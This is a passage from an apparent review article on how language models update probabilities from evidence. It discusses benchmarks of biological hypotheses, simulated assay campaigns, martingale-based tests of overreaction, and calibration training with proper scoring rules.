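Akke and colleagues write that models reproduce this human pattern in card-drawing tasks, but the paper they cite, by Bini and colleagues, doesn't support the claim. Its experiments consist of sixteen psychology questions, a forecasting task and an investment task, and none involves judging which deck a set of cards was drawn from.

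The experiment would be easy to run. Suppose a model sees a red card drawn from one of two equally likely decks. If one deck is 52% red and the other 48%, the model's probability that the card came from the redder deck should rise from 50% to 52%. If the decks are 90% and 10% red, it should rise to 90%. A model that answered 65% in both cases would overreact in the first and underreact in the second. Its average error across many pairs of decks could still be close to zero, so a test that measured only the average would miss these errors.

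## Biological hypotheses judged from up to sixteen experiments

Unlike coin flips, experiments vary in how informative they are. One result may be large and precise, another may be too noisy to show anything, and a third may come from a test of a different drug. An agent has to judge how much weight to give each result before combining them.

### Early tests with stronger and weaker evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models respond to the reliability of evidence. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o science exam questions, each with a passage that contained the correct answer. Every passage had a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger one might cite an authoritative source instead of an anonymous post, give more detail, describe recent work instead of old, or report a controlled experiment instead of a witness's observation.

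The models' stated confidence was higher after the stronger passages (p = 0.015), but their token probabilities were not (p = 0.758), and their accuracy did not reliably improve. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Kim and colleagues also tested, was more confident but less accurate after detailed passages than after vague ones. Its average confidence was 98% after detailed passages and 94% after vague ones, while its accuracy was 79.5% and 87%, respectively.

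These tests can show only whether confidence moves in the right direction, because nobody knows exactly how much an authoritative source should raise a probability. Stated judgements may also leave out information that the model has. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that the internal activity of 22 models helps to identify medical claims with weak support, while the grades the models state do not. But an ordinary text classifier identifies these claims about as well, so the signal may come mostly from their wording.

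### Real results, one at a time

To measure overreaction, researchers need evidence whose value they can check against outcomes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from 96,000 biological hypotheses that scientists had already tested. For each hypothesis, the benchmark hides the result of the direct test and shows the model up to sixteen related results. The model estimates the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis, first before seeing any related results and then after each one. Each question comes in a fresh prompt, so the model never sees its earlier answers.

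The hypotheses come from three domains.

| Domain | Hypothesis | What counts as support |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe, drug experiments | A drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line | A change by a factor of more than 1.4 in the stated direction, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 |
| DepMap, gene knockouts | A cancer cell line needs a certain gene to grow | A growth score of −0.5 or lower without the gene, and at least a 50% probability that the need is real |
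| GWAS, studies of human genomes | A genetic variant raises or lowers a trait | A p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ and an effect in the stated direction |

Each result has an effect size or score and a measure of reliability, such as a standard error or a p-value. Bioinformaticians ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. In Tahoe, they ranked results for the same drug in another cell line highest, followed by drugs with the same mechanism, other drugs in the same cell line, and a summary of the drug's effect across the whole genome. Unrelated experiments rank last and make up over a third of the Tahoe evidence. About 88% of the Tahoe results are inconclusive, so the model has to find the few that matter.

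One Tahoe hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a bowel cancer cell line. The prompt contains seven results on a scale where 0 means no change and +1 means activity doubled. The drug raised the gene's activity by 0.83 (standard error 0.09) in a lung cancer line and by 0.15 (standard error 0.06) in another bowel cancer line. The other five results, all for other drugs, showed no clear effect. A model trained on the benchmark gave the hypothesis a probability of 20%. In the hidden experiment, the drug raised the gene's activity by 0.55, so the hypothesis was false.

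### Good rankings and poor probabilities

In July and August 2026, Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning effort. Both ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.752 for Claude Opus 5. AUROC is the chance that a true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a false one, and guessing gives 0.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both gave probabilities that scored worse than always answering 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Half of the hypotheses in the benchmark are true, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277.

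A model can rank hypotheses well and still have a poor Brier score. For example, a model that gave every true hypothesis 20% and every false one 5% would rank them perfectly but have a Brier score of 0.32. The tested models' probabilities were also too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. They differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 26 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24 points for Claude Opus 5.

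The benchmark's design probably explains part of this. Only about 9% of Tahoe measurements are significant, and about 10% of the gene and cell line pairs in DepMap are real dependencies. The standard prompts leave out the fact that the benchmark balances true and false hypotheses, so a model with some knowledge of biology might sensibly start with low probabilities. Claude Opus 5 missed by 33 points in Tahoe and 31 in DepMap, but by only 8 in GWAS, whose source catalogue consists almost entirely of positive findings. Low probabilities alone are therefore weak evidence of bad judgement.

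### Measuring overreaction with a slope

A model can start from a bad prior and still respond correctly to evidence. Igoe and colleagues therefore also measured the log-odds updates, using a unit called the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and one deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. They compared the size of the updates with what happened to the hypotheses:

1. They collected the change in a model's log-odds after each new result, leaving out the cases where the stated probability stayed the same.
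2. They sorted these updates into five groups, from the largest falls to the largest rises.
3. For each group they calculated the odds that the hypotheses were true, relative to the odds after updates close to zero. They made the comparison between cases with similar starting beliefs.
4. They fitted a line to the groups, with slope

β = Σ(x × ψ) / Σ(x²)

Here x is a group's average update minus that of the group whose average is closest to zero, and ψ is the same difference in the actual log-odds that a hypothesis is true. If the updates are the right size, ψ equals x in every group and β is 1.

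Suppose a result raises a model's belief in a hypothesis from 50% to 91%, an update of 10 decibans. Hypotheses with this update should have ten times the odds of being true as those that stayed at 50%. If β is 0.13, they have only about 1.35 times the odds, so if half of the hypotheses that stayed at 50% are true, only 57% of those raised to 91% are. The model has therefore overreacted, as it does whenever β is below 1, while a β above 1 means it underreacted. β compares hypotheses with similar starting beliefs, so it doesn't penalise a model for starting too low.

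Every model overreacted, with a slope (β) below 1. The open model Qwen3 (30 billion parameters), answering without reasoning, had the lowest slope at 0.13, which means its updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had higher slopes and overreacted less.

Some of this is measurement noise, as in the experiments of Akke and colleagues. A model that writes its probability as text may give slightly different answers to the same prompt, which pulls β towards zero. But noise can't explain all of it, because a version of Qwen3 that outputs its probability directly, with no random sampling, still had a β of only 0.41.

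### How a model can overreact and barely move

After sixteen results, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of 1.39 decibans towards the truth, the least of any model. That would raise a starting belief of 50% to 58%. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning moved 4.37 decibans, which would raise the same starting belief to 73%.

A model can overreact to single results, barely move over sixteen of them, and be underconfident throughout. Suppose it starts at 20% for every hypothesis and each result moves it by 2 decibans, but only 53% of these moves are towards the truth. A signal that is right 53% of the time justifies an update of about 0.5 decibans, so each move is four times too large. But most of the moves cancel, so after sixteen results the model is on average only about 1.9 decibans closer to the truth. It ends at about 28% for a typical true hypothesis and 14% for a typical false one. Half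 of the hypotheses are true, so its probabilities are still far too low.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows why so much movement for so little gain is suspicious. For a Bayesian, movement in beliefs equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). If a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but either side is equally likely to be the favored one, a single flip moves the belief that it favors heads from 50% to either 60% or 40%. The squared change is 0.01, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.24. An agent whose beliefs keep moving a long way without becoming more certain is probably responding to noise.

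*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) describes a related combination in a model of human judgement. People in the model give their prior beliefs too little weight, so they both overreact to new information and hold beliefs that are too moderate on average. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals, and the same tendency would also cause errors here because most of the evidence is weak. The single slope β can't test for it because it averages over weak and strong results.

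### Order and relevance

Igoe and colleagues checked whether the order of the evidence mattered by placing one compelling result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine uninformative ones. In a second test they took a supporting result and made an opposite one by reversing its effect. They then compared the update from both together with the sum of the updates from each alone, which should match if the results are independent. (Related experiments needn't be fully independent, so a small departure isn't necessarily an error.)

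The table gives the results in decibans. In the first column, a positive number means that the compelling result had more influence when it came first. Ibis0 refers to the trained versions of Qwen3.

| Model | Extra effect of coming first | Departure from adding up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
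| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The order effects were small. Even the largest changed the odds by only about a quarter, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. The models had more difficulty with conflicting evidence. When Qwen3 without reasoning saw two conflicting results together, its odds differed by a factor of almost six from those implied by adding its separate responses in log odds.

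On average, supporting results raised every model's belief, opposing results lowered it, and inconclusive ones had little effect. The models judged relevance less well. In Tahoe, all except Ibis0 gave too much influence to the genome-wide summary, which covers thousands of genes and provides little information about the one in question. Claude Opus 5 preferred it to more specific measurements. In GWAS, models gave too much influence to the same variant's effects on other traits, relative to other variants in the same gene that affect the same trait.

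In Tahoe, all the models also gave drugs with the same mechanism less influence than the experts' ranking implies. The models may have been right to do so. In the belumosudil example, the prompt labels another drug as having the same mechanism only because both are inhibitors, although they act on different proteins. The reasoning model identified the mismatch and disregarded that result. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements may reflect flaws in the ranking.

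### Training on proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the stated probability and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other answer does worse. Igoe and colleagues trained two versions of Ibis0 by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for stating probability p was

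reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

If the hypothesis has a probability q of being true, the expected reward is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is zero when p equals q. With q at 70%, an answer of 70% earns 0.79 on average and an answer of 100% earns 0.70. A reward based on the absolute difference between p and the outcome would not work, because the best answer would be 100% whenever q was above 50%.

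This training needs only outcomes, whereas training on a Bayesian's answers needs someone to calculate them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar reward to teach a smaller model how confident to be in its own answers. On the type of question used in training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for being correct, and the two models were almost equally accurate. On six other sets of questions, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.46. Ibis0 applies the idea to the results of outside experiments.

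One version of Ibis0 states its probability immediately, another reasons first, and the third, a classifier, outputs a single number instead of text. The classifier learns from a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. Training prompts contained between 2 and 16 results, so the models had to give good probabilities from both small and large amounts of evidence.

| Model | AUROC | Average miss, percentage points | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
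|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.661 | 31 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.704 | 27 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 26 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 24 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.773 | 3 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.733 | 3 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 7 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

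Training raised β from 0.13 to 0.89 in the version without reasoning, the only model whose margin of error includes 1. However, the trained model left its stated probability unchanged after 68% of the results. The slope excludes those cases, so it would not show whether a model failed to react when it should have.

The classifier made the best forecasts but had a β of only 0.41 and the largest order effect, so a good Brier score doesn't guarantee that a model responds correctly to each result. Some of its success came from its prior predictions. In GWAS, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before receiving any evidence, and sixteen results added only 5 points. The training evidence contained the hidden result for 53% of the GWAS test hypotheses, but removing all such overlaps changed the average Brier scores by no more than 0.005, so memorisation explains little of the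 gain.

### What recalibration and a better prompt can do

Much of the gain in the Brier score is available without training the model. The last column of the table shows what happens after Platt scaling, which adjusts the stated probabilities with two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Igoe and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each model and domain, using half of the hypotheses, and applied them to the other half. Claude Opus 5 improved from 0.277 to 0.200, slightly better than the trained model that reasons. The classifier still did better, at 0.171, because recalibration barely changes how a model ranks the hypotheses.

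The formula multiplies every log-odds update by the same factor a, so it could in principle also correct a general tendency to overreact. But it can't reduce the influence of an irrelevant summary while increasing that of a relevant measurement. It also requires past hypotheses with known outcomes from the same domain, which an agent working with a new kind of experiment won't have.

Telling the models to start from a prior of 50%, which needs no such data, modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse. So either a wrong assumption about how many hypotheses are true is only part of the problem, or a simple instruction doesn't fix that assumption.

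### What transfers to a new domain

Igoe and colleagues also trained classifiers on two domains and tested them on the third. The classifiers kept 70% of the improvement in the Brier score when the third domain was Tahoe, 46% when it was DepMap and 26% when it was GWAS. They beat a constant answer of 50% only in DepMap.

They kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The benchmark may explain part of the calibration result, since half of the hypotheses are true in every domain. A classifier that had learned to keep its probabilities near 50% on average would seem well calibrated in all three domains, but it would be overconfident in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true.

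### Choosing the next experiment

In the last test, the model was given a hypothesis and sixteen experiments with hidden results, and chose which result to reveal next. One approach was to ask the model for the most informative experiment. The other was to calculate each experiment's expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after its result is revealed.

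For each candidate experiment, a separately trained model generated one hypothetical result that supported the claim the experiment tested and one that didn't. The Ibis0 classifier estimated how likely each kind of result was and what its belief would be afterwards. A program then chose the experiment with the largest expected gain.

The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, where a belief of 50% has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain belief has none. The best directly prompted model's choice reduced it by 0.062 bits, which gives the 2.5-fold advantage that Igoe and colleagues report. A random choice reduced it by 0.023 bits.

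But the same classifier that guided the choices also measured the gain for every method. This favours experiments that change the classifier's belief, and the classifier is known to overreact. When Igoe and colleagues compared the probability it gave to the correct answer, the calculated choices were only slightly better than those of Claude Opus 5, though they needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choices to reach the same probability. Despite its training, Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked directly for the best experiment.

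## Assay campaigns in which the agent chooses what to measure again

Laboratory assays take time and money, and their readings are noisy. An agent with a fixed assay budget has to divide it between testing new candidates and re-testing promising ones. If it re-tests too little, it may rely on a lucky reading, while too much re-testing uses up the budget on precise estimates of a few mediocre candidates.

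### Sixty measurements and one final pick

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, introduced Wellocate, a simulated assay campaign in which every candidate has a known true value. A candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 of them. The main landscape, called the grid, is computer-generated, and a campaign on it works like this:

1. The prompt gives the agent a starting candidate and its true value, 6.87. The best candidate is worth 8.76.
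2. In each of 15 rounds, the agent orders four measurements, which makes 60 in total. It can order new candidates or repeat old ones.
3. The simulator rejects orders for the 93% of candidates that don't work at all, much as most random protein variants fail to function. After three rejected replacements, the agent loses the slot.
4. About 15% of the other orders fail and return nothing. The rest return the true value plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. This figure comes from the counting error in a real protein experiment.
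5. After the last round, the agent nominates one candidate and scores its true value.

In every round, the agent gets a fresh prompt containing the full history. It has no tools or other memory, and the prompt doesn't mention measurement error.

Noise of this size can easily make a candidate look better than it is. Suppose an agent measures 20 candidates once each, and all of them have a true value of 7.5. The highest of the 20 readings will be about 8.5 on average, close to the best value on the landscape. A second reading of the same candidate would average 7.5.

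Because the true values are known, Karim and Keon could split the shortfall of the final pick into two parts:

exploration loss = best true value on the landscape − best true value among the measured candidates

selection loss = best true value among the measured candidates − true value of the final pick

Exploration loss is large when the agent never measured the good candidates, and selection loss is large when it measured a good one but nominated a worse one. Re-testing reduces selection loss, but each re-test uses a slot that could have gone to a new candidate.

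### Too many re-tests or too few

Three simple programs served as baselines. The guessing rule re-tests its current best candidate a fixed number of times each round and fills the other slots with untried candidates that differ from it by one letter. The informed rule does the same but is given information about which candidates work. The model-guided rule scores each letter by the average reading of the candidates that contain it, tests the candidates with the best predicted totals, and spends the last three rounds re-testing its top four. Karim and Keon set the number of re-tests for the first two rules after seeing which number worked best, an advantage the language models didn't have.

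The table gives the results on the grid. The re-testing share is the fraction of used slots that went to a candidate the agent had already ordered.

| | Re-testing share | Final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
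| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | | |
| Informed rule | 23% | 8.00 | | |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested candidates far more than any of the rules did. They chose well among the candidates they had measured, but measured too few. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule, but in 78% of its campaigns it nominated a candidate it had measured only once, compared with 2% for the guessing rule.

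Every model picked slightly worse candidates than the guessing rule did. The rule covered 53% of the distance from the starting candidate to the best one, and the models covered 40% to 47%.

The three heavy re-testers ran with reasoning switched off, while the other two ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the comparison between the groups isn't entirely fair. But even with reasoning switched on, Opus 4.7 still re-tested 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 82%. Both tried more candidates, yet their final picks got worse, mainly because the best candidates they found were worse.

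### Re-testing when readings are exact

Noise does not seem to be the only reason agents re-test. Karim and Keon set the noise to zero for the three heavy re-testers without telling them, though the agents could find out because a repeat now returned exactly the same number. After seeing their first repeat, the agents still used between 52% and 98% of their slots on candidates they had already measured successfully, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

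A separate test used a single round with a fixed history in which the best candidate already had two readings. The simulator rejected nothing. The table shows the share of orders that repeated an earlier measurement.

| | Exact readings, prompt says so | Exact readings, prompt doesn't say | Noisy readings, prompt says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 24% | 24% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 51% | 95% |
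| DeepSeek V3.1 | 56% | 49% | 94% |

Noise raised re-testing by 38 to 50 percentage points. But the models also repeated measurements a quarter to over half of the time when the prompt said that readings were exact, even though repeating an exact reading adds no information. The risk of losing slots to rejected orders doesn't explain the re-testing either, because all three models still re-tested at least 75% of the time in the full campaign when a rejected order didn't use up a slot.

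### What reduces re-testing

Karim and Keon tested three explanations for the heavy re-testing, each with a different aid. If the agents lose track of their results, a ledger listing the number of readings, the mean and the standard error for each candidate should help. If they don't know where to look, a note explaining how the letters determine the value should help. If they run out of ideas, a list of ten untried candidates, each differing by one letter from one of their three best, should help. The table shows the change in re-testing share on the grid, in percentage points.

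| | Ledger | Note on the landscape | List of untried candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |

The ledger's failure makes sense because these three models lose value by not finding better candidates to measure, and a tidier record of old candidates doesn't help with that. Written counts help a model weigh its evidence if it calculates with them, as the coin experiments showed, but these models already chose well among the candidates they had measured.

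The list had its largest effect on GB1, one of two real protein datasets that Karim and Keon also used. They scrambled the names of the amino acids because models may have memorised the data. (With the real names, Opus 4.7 named the best GB1 variant in the first round of 11 of 20 campaigns.) Without the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash used its 60 measurements on an average of 3.9 different candidates, and DeepSeek V3.1 on an average of 2.4. The list raised the value of their final picks from about 1 to more than 4.

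Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run short of new candidates worth trying, but their rejection figures suggest that the models stopped looking before they ran out. The models' proposals were about as good as the guessing rule's, since the simulator rejected 72% of the new names from the models and 74% of those from the rule, although the rule kept going through 83 rejections per campaign while the models averaged 17. Besides supplying names, the list gives the agent a ranking of the candidates from a statistical model fitted to its readings, and that ranking is part of the work the agent was supposed to do.

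### Checking the leaders at the end

The obvious remedy for Gemini 3.1 Pro is to check the leading candidates before choosing one. Karim and Keon replayed its grid campaigns from the logs and replaced the four orders in the last round with re-tests of its top three candidates. They then chose a candidate with a fixed rule, which ranked candidates by average reading after pulling averages based on few readings towards the overall average.

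The picks improved by 0.09, which recovers about 23% of the selection loss. Re-testing in the last two rounds recovered about 27%.

The same rule gained almost nothing (0.004) when applied to the original readings. It correctly gives small samples less weight, but when nearly every candidate has one reading, it shrinks all the averages by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed more readings, but by the last round it had dozens of candidates with one reading each and only four slots left to check them.

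Karim and Keon suggest that an agent should therefore re-test throughout the campaign, but the replay doesn't test this directly. In another experiment, which complicates the advice, they trained a small program by reinforcement learning on other generated landscapes and ran it on the same grid campaigns as the language models. The program re-tested only about 10% of the time, mostly to retry failed orders, and still picked better than all five models.

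### When a re-test is worth its slot

The right amount of re-testing depends on how the noise compares with the gaps between good candidates. On the grid, the ten best candidates differ by at most a third of the noise's standard deviation, so one reading of each isn't enough to rank them. On GB1 they spread over about three standard deviations, and on PhoQ, the other protein dataset, over nearly seven. At the real assay's noise level, the guessing rule did best with one re-test per round on the grid and none on either protein. Re-testing began to improve results at about four times that noise on PhoQ and eight times on GB1.

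| | GB1, re-testing share | GB1, final pick | PhoQ, re-testing share | PhoQ, final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |
| Model-guided rule | 23% | 5.61 | 25% | 1.89 |
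| Informed rule | 0% | 6.02 | 0% | 2.63 |

Trusting a single reading is mostly harmless on the proteins. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 0.10 on GB1 by choosing the wrong candidate, and 3.76 by never measuring the better ones. Heavy re-testing lowered scores far more on the proteins than on the grid. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the guessing rule on both proteins, but it nominated one candidate in 12 of its 30 GB1 campaigns and another in 14 of its 30 PhoQ campaigns, so its lead on either protein could be luck.

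Some re-testing that looks wasteful in Wellocate might be sensible in a real laboratory, where a repeat can also expose a drifting instrument or a faulty plate, neither of which the simulation includes. Real laboratories also usually pay more to make a new variant than to measure an old one again.

### Beliefs read from reasoning and from choices

Wellocate records what an agent measures and picks during a campaign, but not what it believes. Akke and colleagues, who found that models overreact to new results, measured beliefs during similar campaigns. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets covering two proteins, two chemical reactions, self-assembling peptides, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts. Each campaign had ten rounds of three to ten experiments, and the agent could not repeat an experiment.

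The prompts came in three versions. One gave the chemical names and properties, and another replaced most of the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third disguised the whole problem as a choice among things like cars and trees. Chemical knowledge helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments on average, but the margin of error included zero.

To get a stated belief, the researchers had another model read the agent's reasoning and estimate the probability the agent assigned to each option, such as each ligand, being part of the best candidate. To get an action belief, they calculated each option's share of the batch the agent ordered and blended these shares with an even spread over all the options. The two beliefs had a correlation of 0.76.

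Some of this agreement may be because the reasoning often names the chosen experiments. However, in 35% of batches, an option with the highest stated belief did not appear in the order. Both measures also cover only one component at a time, so they miss beliefs about combinations, such as a ligand that works only at a high temperature.

### Two tests of rational updating

Akke and colleagues applied two tests to these beliefs that don't require knowing the correct answer. Both rely on the martingale property, which means that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change in belief.

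The first test is Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement (the squared changes in probability) with the reduction in uncertainty, with both summed over all the options:

excess movement = average movement − average reduction in uncertainty

Suppose an agent assigns two ligands probabilities of 50% each, moves to 80% and 20% after one batch, and returns to 50% each after the next. Movement, the sum of the squared changes in the two probabilities, is 0.18 for each batch. Uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start, so excess movement averages 0.18 per step. A rational agent's excess movement averages zero over many campaigns, and a positive average means overreaction.

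He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, introduced the second test. It fits a straight line to many changes in belief:

change in belief = M × belief before the change + constant

The slope M, called the Martingale score, should be zero. If M is positive, options that already have a high probability tend to gain more, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. If M is negative, those options tend to lose probability, which is a sign of overreaction. With M at −0.2, an option at 60% loses an average of 8 percentage points relative to one at 20%.

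Noise in the belief readings biases both tests towards overreaction. If V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² the variance of the reading errors, a perfectly rational agent gets

M = −σ² / (V + σ²)

If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the reading errors have a standard deviation of 5, then M is −25/125, or −0.2, and a rational agent appears to overreact strongly. The reading errors also add 2σ² to the measured movement at every step.

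To correct the score, Akke and colleagues brought in the belief from one step earlier, whose reading error has nothing to do with the next change:

corrected M = covariance(next change, previous belief) / covariance(current belief, previous belief)

Random errors make successive changes in measured beliefs point in opposite directions, so they estimated the noise from these reversals and subtracted it from excess movement. This may also remove some real overreaction, because an overreacting agent's beliefs rise and fall back too.

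They checked the corrections on a simulated agent that updated perfectly, with noise added to its beliefs. Before correction, its Martingale score was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024, both of which wrongly indicated overreaction. After correction, the values were 0.002 and −0.001.

### Overreaction to data and entrenchment in reasoning

Even after correction, excess movement was positive and the Martingale score negative in every round, with all three versions of the prompt. The first change in belief was about three times as large as the later ones. Action beliefs gave the same result as stated beliefs. (The metal catalysts are missing from this analysis, because their search space made beliefs too hard to read.)

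These corrections only remove random errors. A judge model that turned moderate beliefs into extreme ones would also make agents appear to overreact, and the judge's estimates were overconfident about which options were good. Action beliefs don't depend on the judge, but choices can also exaggerate beliefs, since an agent that only slightly prefers one ligand may use it in all five experiments. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the error than for its size.

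He and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They gave six models forecasting questions, posts from a forum where people ask others to change their minds, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A judge model scored the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning. The Martingale score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic in which a model reasoned alone. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance decisions and 0.103 for forum posts. On the forecasting questions, greater entrenchment was associated with less accurate probabilities. Across all the experiments, asking the models to think critically made little difference.

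Noise in the readings can't explain these positive scores, because it pushes the score below zero. But the test can't distinguish a model whose belief reinforces itself from one whose belief was strong from the start but understated in its early reports.

The two studies differ mainly in what changed the models' beliefs. The models in He and colleagues' study reasoned without new evidence, whereas those in the biochemical campaigns received new results every round. One model could make both errors, strengthening its view while it reasons and abandoning it too readily when data arrive. Neither study measured both errors in the same campaign.

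### Staying close to the history

Akke and colleagues also found that the models kept choosing experiments close to those already in the prompt, a tendency they call context-stickiness. They measured closeness by counting the components that differ between a proposed experiment and the most similar earlier one. Models with reasoning switched on stayed closer to earlier experiments than every statistical strategy except one that makes a single random change to the best candidate so far.

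The models' reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, and they usually then ordered an experiment they had described as exploratory. But a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to more unusual experiments. Instructing the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty changed none of the measures of exploration. A tool that gave the agent a statistical model's predictions and uncertainties helped only partly.

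To test whether the history caused this, the researchers removed the table of past results from the prompt. The agent could still use the statistical tool, which had learned from the same results. Without the table, the agent's choices were about as spread out as those of a standard statistical strategy that deliberately explores, and they better matched its stated intention to explore.

The researchers had also switched off the tool's filters for excluding options, so they tested the two changes separately with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the history accounted for most of the effect.

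This is good evidence that including the raw results in the prompt keeps the models' choices close together, but weaker evidence that removing them improves an agent. Without the table, the agent has little to go on except the tool's ranking, so its choices are bound to resemble the tool's. Removing the table also had no clear effect on how good the results were. Staying close to known candidates can be a good strategy when good candidates cluster, as they do in Wellocate.

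### Four buttons that separate sampling from inference

In a long campaign, it is hard to tell whether an agent gathers poor evidence or draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game to separate the two. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, but some buttons are unavailable in each round. The player then names the biased one.

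When a press gives red, the odds that its button is the biased one, rather than any particular other button, increase by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A green result divides those odds by 5. Two reds in two presses are therefore stronger evidence than four reds in five presses, because they multiply the odds by 3.2 instead of 2.1.

The inference loss is the difference in success between each player and a program that saw the same results and made the best possible final choice. The sampling loss is the difference in success between that program and one that also chose well which buttons to press.

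People found the biased button in about 61% of games, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. Guessing would find it in 25%. Extended reasoning greatly reduced the models' inference loss but only slightly improved their choice of which buttons to press. The best reasoning models matched or beat people at inference, but the top quarter of people were still clearly better at choosing buttons.

With little or no reasoning, the models did about equally well in short and long games, so they made little use of the additional observations. To find out why, Guiomar and colleagues fitted the same kind of forgetting rule that described the coin-flip predictions, with a discount factor of 1 − β. A β of zero weights all the evidence equally, a positive β discounts early results, and a negative β gives them too much weight. The best models had values near zero, while weaker models had values further from zero,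 some positive and some negative. In one game, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort kept favouring the button that had looked best early on, even after the evidence supported another.

### Settling on one peer

Early results matter even more when the agent can stop testing whatever did badly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two simulated peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. It also included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

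Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 times. They usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and kept choosing it almost to the end, and in many runs that peer was the worse one.

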